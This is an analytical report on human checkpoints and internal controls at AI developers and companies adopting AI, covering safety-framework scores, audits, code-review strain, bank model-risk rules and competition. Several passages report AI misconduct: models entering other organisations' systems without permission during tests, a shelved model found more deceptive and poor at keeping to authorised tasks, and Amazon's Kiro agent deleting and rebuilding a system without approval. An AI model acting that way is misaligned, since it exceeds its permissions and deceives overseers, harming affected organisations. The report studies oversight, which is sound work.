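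Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve AI developers' safety frameworks for SaferAI, a non-profit research group. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, a company got 0% if its framework did not mention the subject and 100% if its treatment was exemplary, with five possible scores in between. Firm commitments ("we will") earned more than tentative ones ("we may"). One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more checked all the scores for consistency. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest at 8%.

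The frameworks barely mention internal auditors, the third line of defence. Seven companies scored zero on this criterion: OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, Cohere, the coding start-up Magic, the chip maker NVIDIA and the South Korean search company Naver. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, because it places its framework under its existing corporate procedures, which include independent internal audit. The framework leaves unclear whether the auditors examine a model's risks or only whether staff followed the procedure. Anthropic and G42, an AI group in Abu Dhabi, scored 25% each for promising some independent review.

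A company with a zero may still have internal auditors. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes internal audit as standard at listed companies, so Amazon, Meta and NVIDIA almost certainly have auditors whom their frameworks don't mention, while Magic may have none.

OpenAI and Naver scored 90% for having a risk committee on the board. OpenAI's committee can demand information from managers and reverse their decisions, and at Naver the board or its risk committee has the final say. Anthropic scored 25% because its directors receive the main safety reports but have no such committee, and the other nine companies scored 10% or less. OpenAI and Naver were also among the seven companies that scored zero for internal audit, so on paper their directors have no auditors to check what managers tell them.

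Anthropic was the only company to describe a dedicated executive for these risks in any detail. Its Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to train or release models and oversees whether the company follows its policy. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer belongs to the first or second line of defence. Giving one person both powers weakens the segregation of duties. Anthropic reduces this risk by having the chief executive share these decisions and by promising staff a way to take complaints about the officer to the board.

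### Companies founded for AI and established companies

Six of the twelve companies were founded to work on AI: Anthropic, OpenAI, G42, xAI, Magic and Cohere. The other six frameworks come from Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, NVIDIA, Naver and Google DeepMind, which began as a start-up but has belonged to Google since 2014.

| Average score | Founded to work on AI | Established |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 19.3% | 14.0% |
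| Analysing risks | 17.8% | 15.8% |
| Reducing risks | 21.3% | 20.0% |
| Governance | 25.8% | 19.0% |
| **Overall** | **21.0%** | **17.2%** |
| Internal audit (part of governance) | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Board risk committee (part of governance) | 19% to 26% | 15% to 23% |

The companies founded for AI did slightly better overall, and the two groups tied on internal audit. The board committee averages are ranges because the nine lowest companies could each have scored 0% or 10%. Randomly splitting the twelve overall scores into two groups of six would produce a gap at least as large as the actual one 44% of the time. For the governance scores, it would do so 38% of the time.

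Anthropic and OpenAI account for the whole lead. The other four companies founded for AI average 15%, less than the established group. G42's score warrants some caution because SaferAI helped it write its framework, though leaving G42 out only lowers its group's average to 20.4%.

The averages also leave out companies that never produced a framework. Stelling and colleagues name six that had promised one but not published it, including Mistral and Zhipu AI. Five were AI start-ups and the sixth is a research institute. If each counted as a zero, the average for the group founded to work on AI would fall to 10.5%, well below the average for established companies. A missing document doesn't prove that a company has no controls, but excluding these companies makes the newer group look better.

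The groups differ more in the kind of control they promise. For external audit, G42 scored 90%, Anthropic 75% and OpenAI 50%, while Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta scored 10% each. Anthropic's outside reviewers would check only whether staff followed the procedures, not whether the procedures work. Amazon, which runs a large cloud-computing business, scored highest for protecting models from theft, at 74%. It could describe security measures it already used elsewhere. Naver, also an established firm, and xAI both scored zero on this measure.

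All these scores measure written promises. A framework can reveal what the PCAOB calls a deficiency in design, but not a deficiency in operation. For example, xAI promised to share its test results, then released its Grok 4 model without the customary report on them. Its draft framework also set specific limits on dangerous abilities. Grok 4 exceeded its limits on hacking ability in July 2025, and xAI left such limits out of the final version that August.

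A company may also have better controls than it describes. California's fines depend on what a company itself has written, so its lawyers have a reason to keep the wording vague, and a large established company probably has more lawyers to advise this. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

### What internal auditors would do at an AI developer

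Gomez and colleagues, who worked with the London group Arcadia Impact, propose that auditors start from an AI developer's biggest risks and agree on a review plan with its board. They describe three levels of review.

Suppose a developer's policy forbids releasing a model with a certain dangerous ability until staff have tested its safeguards and a named executive has approved them. A governance-level auditor would check the last few releases for each approval, its date and the evidence the executive had at the time. At the system level, the auditor might try to open a model file without permission, then check whether the system refused and logged the attempt, and whether anyone responded. In a model-level review, specialists would repeat some of the safety tests and compare the results.

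Gomez and colleagues consider the model-level review the most direct but also the most expensive. They also think it goes out of date the fastest, because users keep finding new ways around safeguards. Governance reviews are cheap and stay valid for longer, but a company can pass them while its technology fails. In 2017, the US credit-reporting company Equifax had written security policies and risk registers, but it left a known software flaw unpatched and attackers exploited it.

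The developer could employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm or combine the two. Its own staff know the systems and can examine secret material without sending it outside the company, but outsiders may not trust them. Engineers who move into the audit team may also end up reviewing controls they designed. An outside firm looks more independent but understands the company less, and the developer must share sensitive information with it.

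Gomez and colleagues favour an internal chief auditor who brings in specialists. Monzo fully outsourced its audit function in 2018, then combined outsourced and in-house audit, and had a largely in-house team by 2024. So a young firm can build up the function in stages, although Monzo's controls on customers were failing for much of that period.

Audits of AI developers are hard to time because major models come out roughly every 110 days, while auditors in most industries review high-risk areas about once a year. On that schedule, a developer could release three models between audits. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, about half the interval between releases. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest yearly governance reviews, more frequent reviews after an incident, and continuous automated checks.

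The paper is a proposal and reports no trial at a developer. The banks' experience suggests that internal auditors can make it hard for directors to claim they didn't know about a problem, but can't make them spend money to fix it. Starling's internal auditors found serious gaps in 2018 and Nationwide's found thousands of misused accounts in 2016, but both institutions took years to act.

### Material weaknesses in stock-market filings

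Safety frameworks contain promises to the public, whereas companies that sell shares make legally binding disclosures to investors. A company that knows of a material weakness normally reports it as a risk.

CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, warned of material weaknesses in its financial reporting and IT systems when it applied to list its shares in March 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Its revenue had grown by more than 700% the previous year. Daloopa, a financial-data company, attributes the weaknesses to gaps in accounting staff and IT automation.

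The weaknesses lasted at least a year. CoreWeave's chief executive and finance chief concluded that its disclosure controls were still not effective at the end of 2025, according to a passage from its annual report on the anonymous website *Primary documents*. The company's report for the first quarter of 2026, *1Q26 10 Q* (2026), still listed its ability to fix the weaknesses among its uncertainties.

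CoreWeave looks like a young company that had outgrown its finance department. Ge and McVay found the same shortage of qualified accounting staff in the first Sarbanes-Oxley disclosures, about twenty years earlier. Judging by the reported causes, AI had not replaced CoreWeave's accountants, and if anything the company had automated too little.

About 9% of US listed companies had a material weakness in their internal controls in the mid-2000s. The rate among newly listed companies is probably higher, because young and fast-growing companies tend to have weaker controls. One case can't show that the rate among AI companies is higher still.

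Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's commentary on the filing, lists ten main points, none of which is a material weakness in internal controls. But Mowshowitz skipped much that he found technical or routine, and companies usually disclose material weaknesses in such passages. His list is therefore only weak evidence that Anthropic had none.

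Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows on its cover that the company did not register as an emerging growth company. Its revenue, almost $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, was too high to qualify. Anthropic therefore does not get the long exemption from an auditor's report on its internal controls. But every newly listed company gets a shorter grace period, so the first such report would normally come with Anthropic's second annual report, in early 2028. Until then, a clean record would mean only that Anthropic's managers had not reported a problem. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, NVIDIA and Google's parent, Alphabet, already have their controls audited every year.

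OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026, according to *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list* (Dina, 2026). Confidential filing lets a company discuss its draft with the SEC before investors see it, including its statements about internal controls.

The Anthropic filing also shows who could overrule the managers. A company owned by the seven founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, but a trust whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic can elect a majority of the board. An internal auditor with a complaint about the chief executive could therefore take it to directors the founders did not choose. However, Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

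Even a full set of filings would not settle whether a developer controls its models well, because a developer could keep perfect accounts while releasing a dangerous model. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic wrote little about the risks to people other than investors.

### Models that entered real systems during tests

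In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google entered other organisations' real systems without permission while the companies were testing the models. CNN reported Meta's case in August, and The Indian Express reported Google's in September. OpenAI and Anthropic were founded to build AI, while Meta and Google were already established, so preventive controls failed at both kinds of company.

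Detection was slow as well. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) report in *Who Can Say No?* that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Anthropic found its own incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search about 141,000 records of past tests. It found three and later a fourth, or about one in 35,000 records. Someone reading 1,000 random records would have had about a 3% chance of finding even one incident, so the search called for software that could check every record.

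Anthropic's models got out through a test environment run by another company. The small banks that relied on Synapse to keep their ledgers had a similar problem, because an outside firm's mistake became a failure of their own controls.

The four companies can't be ranked by their number of incidents, because a developer that reports none may not have looked for any. A fair comparison would require all four to search their records in the same way and publish how many tests they had run.

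### A shelved model and resident assessors

Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

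OpenAI's shelving of the model shows a human checkpoint working. Stelling and colleagues had given OpenAI 75% for its rules on such decisions, the same as Anthropic, G42, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop something is only a claim until someone has used or tested it. By that standard, the shelved model is better evidence of OpenAI's controls than the score is. But it doesn't show that OpenAI is stricter than Microsoft or Amazon, because a company that drops a model before announcing it may leave no public trace.

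Anthropic and OpenAI have also let outside assessors into their offices and systems. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, and Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October, Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had such access. In November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within a scope agreed with OpenAI.

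METR had much less access in 2025, when it reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by the company's models. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR relied mostly on Anthropic's answers to detailed questions and did not inspect the most sensitive evidence. Closer access should make it easier to spot controls that do not operate as designed.

Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, and the two are similar in what they can see. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, while OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask its assessors to delay publication. None of these assessors can stop a release, and they have access because the companies granted it. The FCA, by contrast, could ban Monzo and Starling from taking on high-risk customers, and both banks fixed their controls under those bans.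 Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that banking supervision also began by agreement with the banks, and that legislators made it binding only later.

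## Established companies that add AI, 2023 to 2026

Most established companies buy AI tools rather than develop their own models, and they add those tools to procedures that already include human approvals and reviews. AI can multiply the work each reviewer receives while the written rules stay the same, so a company's controls may weaken even if nobody decides to remove one.

This is clearest in software, because companies keep a record of every change to their code. At most established companies, a programmer submits a change as a pull request, which a colleague reads and can reject before the change goes live. StrongDM's AI team abolished this human review. Other companies have mostly kept it, although AI tools now write much of the code.

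### Ten reviewers and 400 changes

Suppose a company has ten reviewers who each check 20 changes in an eight-hour day, spending 24 minutes on each. Together they check 200 changes a day. If AI tools double the number of changes to 400, the reviewers can either keep their pace and leave half unchecked when they go live, or check them all in 12 minutes each.

The damage depends on how many faults the changes contain and how many of them reviewers find. Suppose one change in 20 has a serious fault, and a reviewer with 24 minutes finds 60% of those faults.

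| Invented figures, per day | Faulty changes submitted | Stopped | Go live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI, all 200 changes read | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| After AI, half of the 400 unread | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| After AI, all read in half the time, with 40% of faults found | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| After AI, only the riskiest half read, containing 16 of the faults | 20 | About 10 | About 10 |
| After AI, ten extra reviewers and all 400 read in full | 20 | 12 | 8 |

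Reviewing every change quickly catches more faults than leaving half unread, as long as hurried reviewers still find more than 30% of the faults. Even if the company hires ten more reviewers, twice as many faults get through as before, because it makes twice as many changes. AI might also write code with fewer faults than people do. If serious faults fell from one change in 20 to one in 70, the company that leaves half its changes unread would let through no more of them than before.

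Even if reviewers hurry, they sign every change, and the company complies with a policy that a colleague must review each one. In the PCAOB's terms, such hurried review is a deficiency in operation.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software firm, whose main program dates from 2012, told its engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of changes each completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the firm's developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026. The firm almost reached its target in the tenth month, by which time it labelled about 90% of changes as written by AI.

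The volume of changes rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. Reviewers still commented on only about three reviews a month each, so the share of reviews with a human comment fell by about half, and more of the rest were bare approvals. Within months of the announcement, software was reviewing more changes than people were.

The share of changes that programmers later reversed did not rise, and neither did the rate of later fixes. This is good evidence that lighter human review did not sharply raise the rate of visible faults. The AI reviewers may have caught what people missed, or the human reviews may never have caught much. But with about three times as many changes, the same rate means about three times as many reversals. Some faults also take years to appear, as Knight Capital's did.

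Output rose more in code created since 2022 and barely rose in the company's older code. Review of an established firm's oldest systems may therefore continue at about the same pace for a while, with the pressure falling on newer systems. He and his colleagues warn that the company's gains are probably above average because it suited AI unusually well and didn't limit staff use of the tools.

Reviewers elsewhere describe the same strain. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large multinational software company. The company is probably Microsoft, where three of the four authors work. The developers reported more and larger changes, less careful submissions from colleagues, and shallow or skipped reviews. Only about 9% of those invited responded, and people who were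 struggling may have been more likely to do so.

Some of the change was welcome. In the survey, 71% said their code reviews had shifted towards larger questions, such as a program's design and purpose, while 14% disagreed. AI tools had fixed many small errors before a person looked, which may leave reviewers more time to consider whether a change is needed at all.

Developers who used AI to review code found it no easier to keep up with the volume than those who didn't, though the busiest reviewers may also have been the most likely to try it. Half of the respondents said that review had become less useful for learning new approaches, while 28% disagreed. If that continues, companies could have fewer people able to judge AI's code in a few years.

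Other figures come from vendors with a commercial interest. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026), a newsletter from the software-analytics vendor DX, cites a study of Meta in which changes per developer rose 51% in a year and lines of code per change rose 106%. Together, these increases imply about three times as much code per developer, so a count of changes alone understates the load on reviewers.

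Faros AI, another analytics vendor, found that the number of changes going live without any review at its clients was 31.3% higher in periods of high AI use than in periods of low use, according to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026). If the total number of changes grew just as fast, the unreviewed share stayed the same.

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and managers in which 47% said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code those agents had written. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. An agent that reviews its own work probably misses many of the mistakes it made when writing the code.

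There is also evidence that code review can recover. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that in public projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, changes by AI agents were less likely than human changes to be reviewed, but that the gap narrowed after about May 2025. Public projects can also refuse outside work, as the web browser project Ladybird now does by accepting code only from its own maintainers. A company that has told its staff to double their output can hardly refuse what they submit, but it can make them do more of the checking first. Newman and colleagues recommend that programmers run an AI review of their changes and correct the problems it finds before asking a colleague to look.

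### Amazon's outages and the disputed sign-off rule

Amazon was reviewing its engineers' code long before AI tools were involved in some of its outages in 2025 and 2026. Journalists and the company disagree about how much the tools contributed and whether Amazon then added a new human check. The journalists relied on unnamed employees and internal documents. Amazon knows more about the events, but it sells AI coding tools and so has a commercial interest in how they are seen.

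In mid-December 2025, a service that shows customers of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), what they are spending failed for 13 hours in a region of mainland China. The Financial Times reported on the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to GeekWire, they said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had decided to delete and rebuild the system it was working on. Amazon confirmed the outage but blamed a person who had set up access rights wrongly, a mistake it said could have happened with any tool.

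The two explanations are compatible, because the wrong access rights let the agent bypass human approval. According to Gizmodo's summary of the newspaper's report, Kiro normally needs two people to approve a change, but in this case it had the permissions of an engineer with unusually broad access and went ahead without approval. Amazon, an established company, responded to the incident by requiring review by a colleague for access to live systems.

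The second dispute concerns Amazon's retail website, which had four severe incidents in one week in early March 2026. In the worst, shoppers could not check out or see prices for about six hours. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reported that the Financial Times had seen a briefing note for a meeting on 10 March, which described a trend of incidents and listed AI-assisted changes among the factors. The newspaper also saw an email in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the website's technology, reportedly said that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

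Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the Financial Times saw two versions of the meeting document, and that the reference to AI had been deleted from the later one. CNBC separately obtained documents in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

Amazon denied most of this in a public statement. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, according to Amazon, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said it had introduced no new approval requirement for engineers who use AI, and *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the company repeated this to Fortune.

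Some outlets, including The Decoder, reported the sign-off rule as fact, but their source was the Financial Times. CNBC's documents are evidence of extra checks on critical systems, but Amazon could have added those without a rule about AI. The email may have described a plan that Amazon dropped or never enforced. Managers probably at least proposed the rule, but there is no good evidence that it took effect.

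In its denial, Amazon admitted that its systems had let one team's mistake spread further than it should have. That is a gap in preventive control whether a person or an AI tool made the mistake. The outdated wiki is also a problem that comes with age, like the old function in Knight's router. Established companies have thousands of ten-year-old instructions for an AI tool to find, which start-ups don't, and a long-serving colleague might know which ones to ignore.

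A sign-off rule would also strain review capacity. If three of the ten reviewers in the invented company are senior, and junior and mid-level staff use AI to write 240 of the 400 daily changes, each senior engineer must approve 80 a day, or one every six minutes of an eight-hour day. Amazon had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026, many of them in middle management. Nobody has shown that the cuts contributed to the outages, but they left fewer people to do any extra checking.

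### Banks' rules for models

Banks have a formal control for computer models that is much older than chatbots. In April 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank will make bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. The regulators defined a model as a method that turns data into a numerical estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will default.

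The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) makes three main demands, which a bank would meet in turn if it wanted a new model to help decide which small businesses get loans:

- **Sound development and use.** The developers state what the model is for, test it and document how it works.
- **Independent validation.** Staff who neither built the model nor use it, and who have no stake in the result, examine its design, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with what borrowers actually did.
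- **Governance.** The board and senior managers set policies, the bank keeps an inventory of its models, and internal auditors assess whether the whole arrangement works.

The regulators also expected banks to review each model at least once a year and to validate models they bought from vendors. They called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the incentives, competence and influence to get a model changed. An established bank that added AI to its lending therefore already had staff whose job was to look for faults in its models. An AI start-up without a banking licence was not subject to these expectations, although a bank that bought its product was.

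The guidance did not guarantee good testing, since it was in place while TD Bank left most of its transactions unmonitored.

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the guidance. The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps effective challenge and the expectation that validation generally comes before a model's first use. But it allows a bank with an urgent business need to use a model before validation is complete, if the bank adds safeguards such as limits on use. It also drops the annual review and makes the timing depend on the model. The regulators aimed the text mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and said that they would not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices.

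The revision also leaves out generative AI and AI agents, because the regulators considered them too new and too fast-changing. As a result, the guidance covers a conventional credit-scoring formula but not an agent that reads applicants' emails and recommends loans. The old definition also fit such tools badly, because it covered only methods that produce numbers. The regulators told banks to choose suitable controls for AI themselves, and the OCC announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that it plans to ask for public comments on how banks use AI.

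*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported in October 2026 that three US regulators were asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. In November the OCC published a framework to help its examiners assess generative AI and agents. It calls them "Super Intelligence", after a presidential order that renamed the technology. The framework advises examiners to look at what a system could do if it failed rather than at how sophisticated it is (OCC, 2026), so a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts memos.

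The framework distinguishes two kinds of human control. A "human in the loop" reviews and approves an action before it happens. A "human on the loop" monitors the system and must have both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. Knight Capital's senior staff had the authority to intervene but no practical way to do it. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework creates no enforceable requirements. Established banks still have the staff and habits that the 2011 guidance produced, but they therefore have more freedom to decide how much to apply them to their newest systems.

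### Human review in name only

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn of "fictional human oversight", where an organisation keeps a person in the process who can no longer scrutinise the machine's recommendations. They argue that review fails if the reviewer lacks time, evidence or authority. The article has no new data, but the earlier cases fit its argument. Blueacorn's reviewers lacked time, Citigroup's trader lacked evidence and NatWest's cash-centre staff lacked authority.

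Some reviewers have all three and still defer to AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast X-rays using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced 46%.

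Senior radiologists resisted bad AI suggestions about twice as well as beginners, which gives some support to having senior staff approve AI's work. But even the senior radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was bad. No patient's treatment depended on the answers, so the radiologists may have been less careful than they would be at work.

The order of the steps probably matters, because a reviewer who forms an opinion before seeing the AI's answer has something to compare it with. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that people who approve important actions explain their decision in their own words, and that firms save this effort for the cases that need it. Software could carry out low-risk actions alone, a person would confirm medium-risk ones after seeing the evidence, and high-risk ones would need verification from a separate source. COSO's advice on matching transactions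 follows similar reasoning.

A company can look for nominal review in its existing records. In the invented company, a careful reviewer should reject about 3% of changes, because 5% have a serious fault and the reviewer finds 60% of those. Such a reviewer would have about a 0.2% chance of approving 200 changes in a row. A long run of approvals therefore suggests that the reviewer has stopped checking, unless the changes have become much better. The company could plant a few known faults to find out which explanation is right.

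### Automation and the quality of financial controls

The evidence on automation is more favourable for financial controls than for code review and loan models. In *Does automation improve financial reporting?*, the accounting researcher Musaib Ashraf found that companies that automated their controls over financial reporting were less likely to have material weaknesses. This fits GAO's favourable view of automated controls. However, companies that can afford to automate also tend to have better-staffed finance departments, which may explain part of the difference. The result also applies more to software that follows set rules than to AI agents.

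Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues (2022), in *Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process?*, used employees' CVs to measure how much 36 large US audit firms had invested in AI. An increase in investment of one standard deviation went with a 5% reduction in the likelihood that a client would later have to correct its accounts. These were established firms where partners reviewed their staff's work, so AI was added to human checks without replacing all of them. The study covers years before generative AI, and firms that invest in AI may also be improving in other ways.

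The same increase in AI investment was also associated with 3.6% fewer accounting employees after three years and 7.1% fewer after four. The audits improved before most of these cuts, so the study is weaker evidence about audit quality after teams had been smaller for some time.

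## Does competition from new firms remove human checkpoints?

Most established companies still ask a person to approve a code change or a loan, even where AI has left that person too little time to do it well. They might drop the approval altogether if newer rivals without one took their customers. The argument that this will happen has five steps:

1. Human checkpoints cost money and slow down the work.
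2. Customers prefer a firm that is faster or cheaper.
3. New firms that never had the checkpoints therefore gain customers.
4. Established firms remove their own checkpoints to keep up.
5. No outside force restores them.

All five have to be true of the same checkpoint, and how many are true depends a lot on which checkpoint it is.

### Which checkpoints customers want to avoid

The senior colleague might spend five minutes approving the furniture maker's $40,000 timber payment, which costs about $5 at $60 an hour. Customers never see this check, so a rival that skipped it would save $5 and gain no sales. Competition therefore gives the furniture maker almost no reason to drop it.

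A check costs much more when a customer is waiting. Suppose a bank employee spends ten minutes reviewing each account application, at a cost of $10, and applicants wait a day for the result. If 5% of them go elsewhere, and a customer is worth $300 to the bank, the delay costs another $15 per applicant. Software that answers immediately avoids both costs.

Whom the check protects also matters. Most people would accept a short delay before their bank sends their savings to a stranger, because their own money is at risk. Questions meant to catch money launderers protect other people and mostly annoy honest customers. Monzo advertised that it had no address check. The five steps are therefore most plausible for checks that delay customers and protect other people.

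Some checkpoints also pay for themselves. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the cord on Toyota's production lines, which any worker may pull without punishment to stop the whole factory. Stopping a factory is expensive, yet Toyota grew into one of the world's largest carmakers with the cord in place. Presumably it is cheaper to fix a fault on the line than in cars already sold.

### Vehicle inspections in New York

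A driver who takes an old car for an emissions test wants it to pass, but a lenient test harms other people who breathe the exhaust. The inspector is a human checkpoint who can fail the car until the owner repairs it. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) examined whether stations with more rivals nearby passed more cars, using 28 million tests at 11,423 stations in New York State from 2007 to 2010.

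The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations could not compete on price. They had a strong reason to please drivers, because most stations also did repairs, and owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the next year.

Each additional rival within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, was associated with a pass rate 0.07 percentage points higher, or 0.09 points higher after controlling for each car's model, age, mileage and neighbourhood. About 7,000 of every 100,000 cars failed, so a difference of 0.07 points is equivalent to 70 fewer failures per 100,000 cars, or 1% fewer failures.

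Station locations were not random, so areas with many stations might differ from others in ways besides competition. The researchers therefore looked at cases where competition should make little or no difference. Some stations tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a city government's or a utility's, and had no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of stations nearby. Nearby competitors also had no clear effect on results for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations.

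The most persuasive evidence concerns cheating by erasing the fault codes in a car's computer before a test. Erasing the codes also resets several indicators, which recover only after the car has been driven for a while. New York allowed cars from 1996 to 2000 to take the test with two indicators still reset, and newer cars with only one, so cheating was easier on the older cars. Each extra rival raised the older cars' pass rate by 0.25 points and left the newer cars' rate unchanged. The mechanics faced the same competition in both cases, but the stricter limit made it harder for them to respond by cheating on the newer cars.

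This is good evidence that competition can weaken a human check, though the effect is small compared with the total amount of cheating. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York estimated that inspectors fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed, though those inspections used an older test that was easier to fake. Many stations were probably lenient even without a rival nearby. But drivers can travel further than two blocks, so counting only nearby stations misses some of the competition.

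New stations were more lenient than established ones only in crowded places, although Bennett and colleagues conclude that new stations led the race to the bottom. Each nearby rival raised the pass rate by 0.29 points at stations in their first year, about four times the 0.07-point increase at established ones. However, with no rivals nearby, a new station's pass rate was 0.96 points lower than an established one's. At these rates, new stations become more lenient only when they have at least five rivals within 0.2 miles. Only about 6% of all stations had that many, so the newcomers were stricter in most places.

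About 40% of new stations closed in their first year and another 34% in their second, so a new station with many nearby rivals had good reason to fear losing a customer.

### Why honest owners might give in

Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, explains how misconduct can spread among owners who dislike it. He assumes that owners will pay something to behave well but, as with most things people buy, will pay less for it when their income falls. If one firm cuts its costs by hiring children, it can lower its prices, which reduces its competitors' profits. Owners who would have paid to avoid child labour can then no longer afford to, even though their values have not changed.

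On this account, checks should last longest at firms with comfortable profits. Shleifer gives the example of Nike, whose famous brand earns it enough extra income that protesters can persuade it not to use child labour. He doubts that persuasion would work on a manufacturer with no profit to spare, and he expects governments will often fail to restrain cost-cutting competition where enforcement is weak. But he is hopeful about the long run, because competition also makes societies richer, and richer societies spend more on ethical conduct. His paper illustrates how competition can undermine ethical conduct with five examples, but does not measure how strong the effect is.

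Other economists have reached more favourable results with mathematical models. Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, conclude that intense competition does not crowd out the ethics of suppliers who care about the consequences of their actions, though it may lower the standards of unusually ethical suppliers and non-profits. Thanassoulis (2022) finds that markets with many small firms are not vulnerable to misconduct if firms respond to a newcomer by specialising, or if the ethical dilemma provokes an emotional response. A bank might specialise by advertising its caution to customers who worry about fraud.

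All three papers concern moral choices. But many human checkpoints exist to catch mistakes that would cost the firm itself money, and even a purely self-interested owner has a reason to keep those checkpoints.

### Lenders that faced online rivals

Studies of what happened to lenders after technology companies entered their markets have found conflicting results. Elekdag, Emrullahu and Ben Naceur (2025), in *Does FinTech Increase Bank Risk-taking?*, compared more than 10,000 lenders in 57 countries from 2012 to 2020. They measured safety with the z-score, which adds a lender's return on assets to its capital as a share of assets, then divides the sum by how much its returns vary. A bank with a 1% return, 9% capital and returns that typically vary by half a percentage point scores 20, meaning its returns would have to fall by 20 times their usual variation to wipe out its capital.

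Lenders scored worse where there was more online lending and fundraising. The largest estimate implies that a typical lender's score falls by about a fifth when this activity doubles. The relationship was strongest for small cooperative banks and weakest for large commercial ones. There were also signs that more fintech sometimes went with less risk in countries with strong institutions.

Competition can lower a lender's score even if its loan officers are as careful as before, because it reduces profits and lower profits directly reduce the score. Elekdag and colleagues attribute most of the change at the commercial and cooperative banks they examined to weaker profitability. Their largest estimate relies on differences in internet use between countries to isolate the effect of fintech, but internet use probably affects banks in other ways. The study is therefore weak evidence that banks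 removed checks.

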